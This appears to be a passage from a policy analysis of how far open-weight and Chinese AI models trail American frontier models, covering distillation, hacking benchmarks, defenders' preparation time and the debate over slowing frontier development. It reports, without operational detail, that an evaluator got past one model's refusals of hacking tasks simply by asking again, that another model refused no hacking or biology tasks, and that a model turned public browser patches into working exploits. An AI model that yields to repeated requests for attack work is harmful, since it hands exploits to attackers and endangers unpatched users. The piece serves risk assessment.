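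Differences in performance across subjects also hint at distillation. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. If closed models refuse to write exploits, a developer distilling from them has no exploit traces to train on. But writing exploits is also a long, difficult task, so a developer with less compute would probably trail anyway.

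Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. The longer lag could reflect less distillation, because an American company has more to lose from breaking a rival's terms of service, but it could just as easily reflect different budgets, staff and priorities.

The best natural experiment may be in progress. If Anthropic's new defences have cut harvesting from Claude by 90% or more, Chinese models that start training in 2027 will have much less of its output to learn from. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after the change to show the effect. Followers could also switch to other teachers, so a stable lag would show only that they don't depend on Claude. A developer could run a cleaner test by training one base model twice with the same reinforcement learning, once with a rival's traces and once without. Chinese companies may well have done this, but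 they have little reason to publish the result.

### Dangerous capabilities in models that anyone can download

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone. AISI calls this preparation time. A closed developer can watch for misuse and ban users, but an open-weight model's safeguards are easy to remove, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

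Suppose an open-weight model will match a closed one's hacking ability in six months. If defenders get access to the closed model after one month, need three more to find and fix the worst flaws, and users take another month to install the updates, users are protected with a month to spare. If the open-weight model caught up in four months instead, attackers would have the ability a month before users were protected.

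Security updates create a risk. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So even after defenders have fixed a flaw, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to exploit it against anyone who hasn't yet received the fix.

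Cost and refusals did little to limit these models. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused short tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on them.

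An average lag may be a poor guide to the abilities that matter most. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A lag of four to seven months would have brought those abilities to open-weight models between August and November. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest that the hardest of them were taking longer. Even so, a wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October worried Lambert enough to prompt *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which describes that moment as when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize".

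### If the leaders slowed down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for "pacing" the frontier, which means developing new models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. A common objection is that China would overtake the United States. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, China's present lag is little help in judging this objection, because what matters is how large the lag would be if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of Chinese progress is homegrown.

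Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and two followers, each 8 points behind, keep pace. They would look identical on every measure of lag, but the first could improve by 12 points a year on its own, while the second could manage only 4 and gets the rest by copying the leader. If the leader then slowed to 7 points a year, the first follower would catch up in about 19 months and then pull ahead. The second could approach the leader but not stay in front, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. If the leader also cut off access to its outputs, the second follower would fall behind by 3 points a year.

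*America First* points out that some people who say a US slowdown would let China overtake the United States also say that Chinese progress comes from American models. If they are right about the source of that progress, a US slowdown would slow China too, which makes their first claim much weaker. People who think distillation matters little can object to a unilateral slowdown more consistently, because they expect Chinese developers to carry on largely as before.

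In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow frontier development because its main advantage over China is its compute, rather than its research lead of a few months. Parrack puts US compute at about nine times China's, while Wang puts it at seven times. Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The lab could then give up some of that speed and still match its rival. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies of them.

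The argument depends on China being unable to take the lead in research by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying secret methods. Parrack acknowledges that if China can do so, the lead is "functionally illusory". A slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security, but it would also give followers longer to collect outputs from the best model on sale. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the American sources of Chinese progress. They think it may contribute a great deal and is easier to stop than most of the others.

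Compute could also matter more as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI expects companies that can run more of the best models to speed up their work more than their competitors, which would widen the lag even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. A leader that slowed its research would lose part of this advantage during the slowdown, but it could keep its chips and speed up again if a rival came too close.
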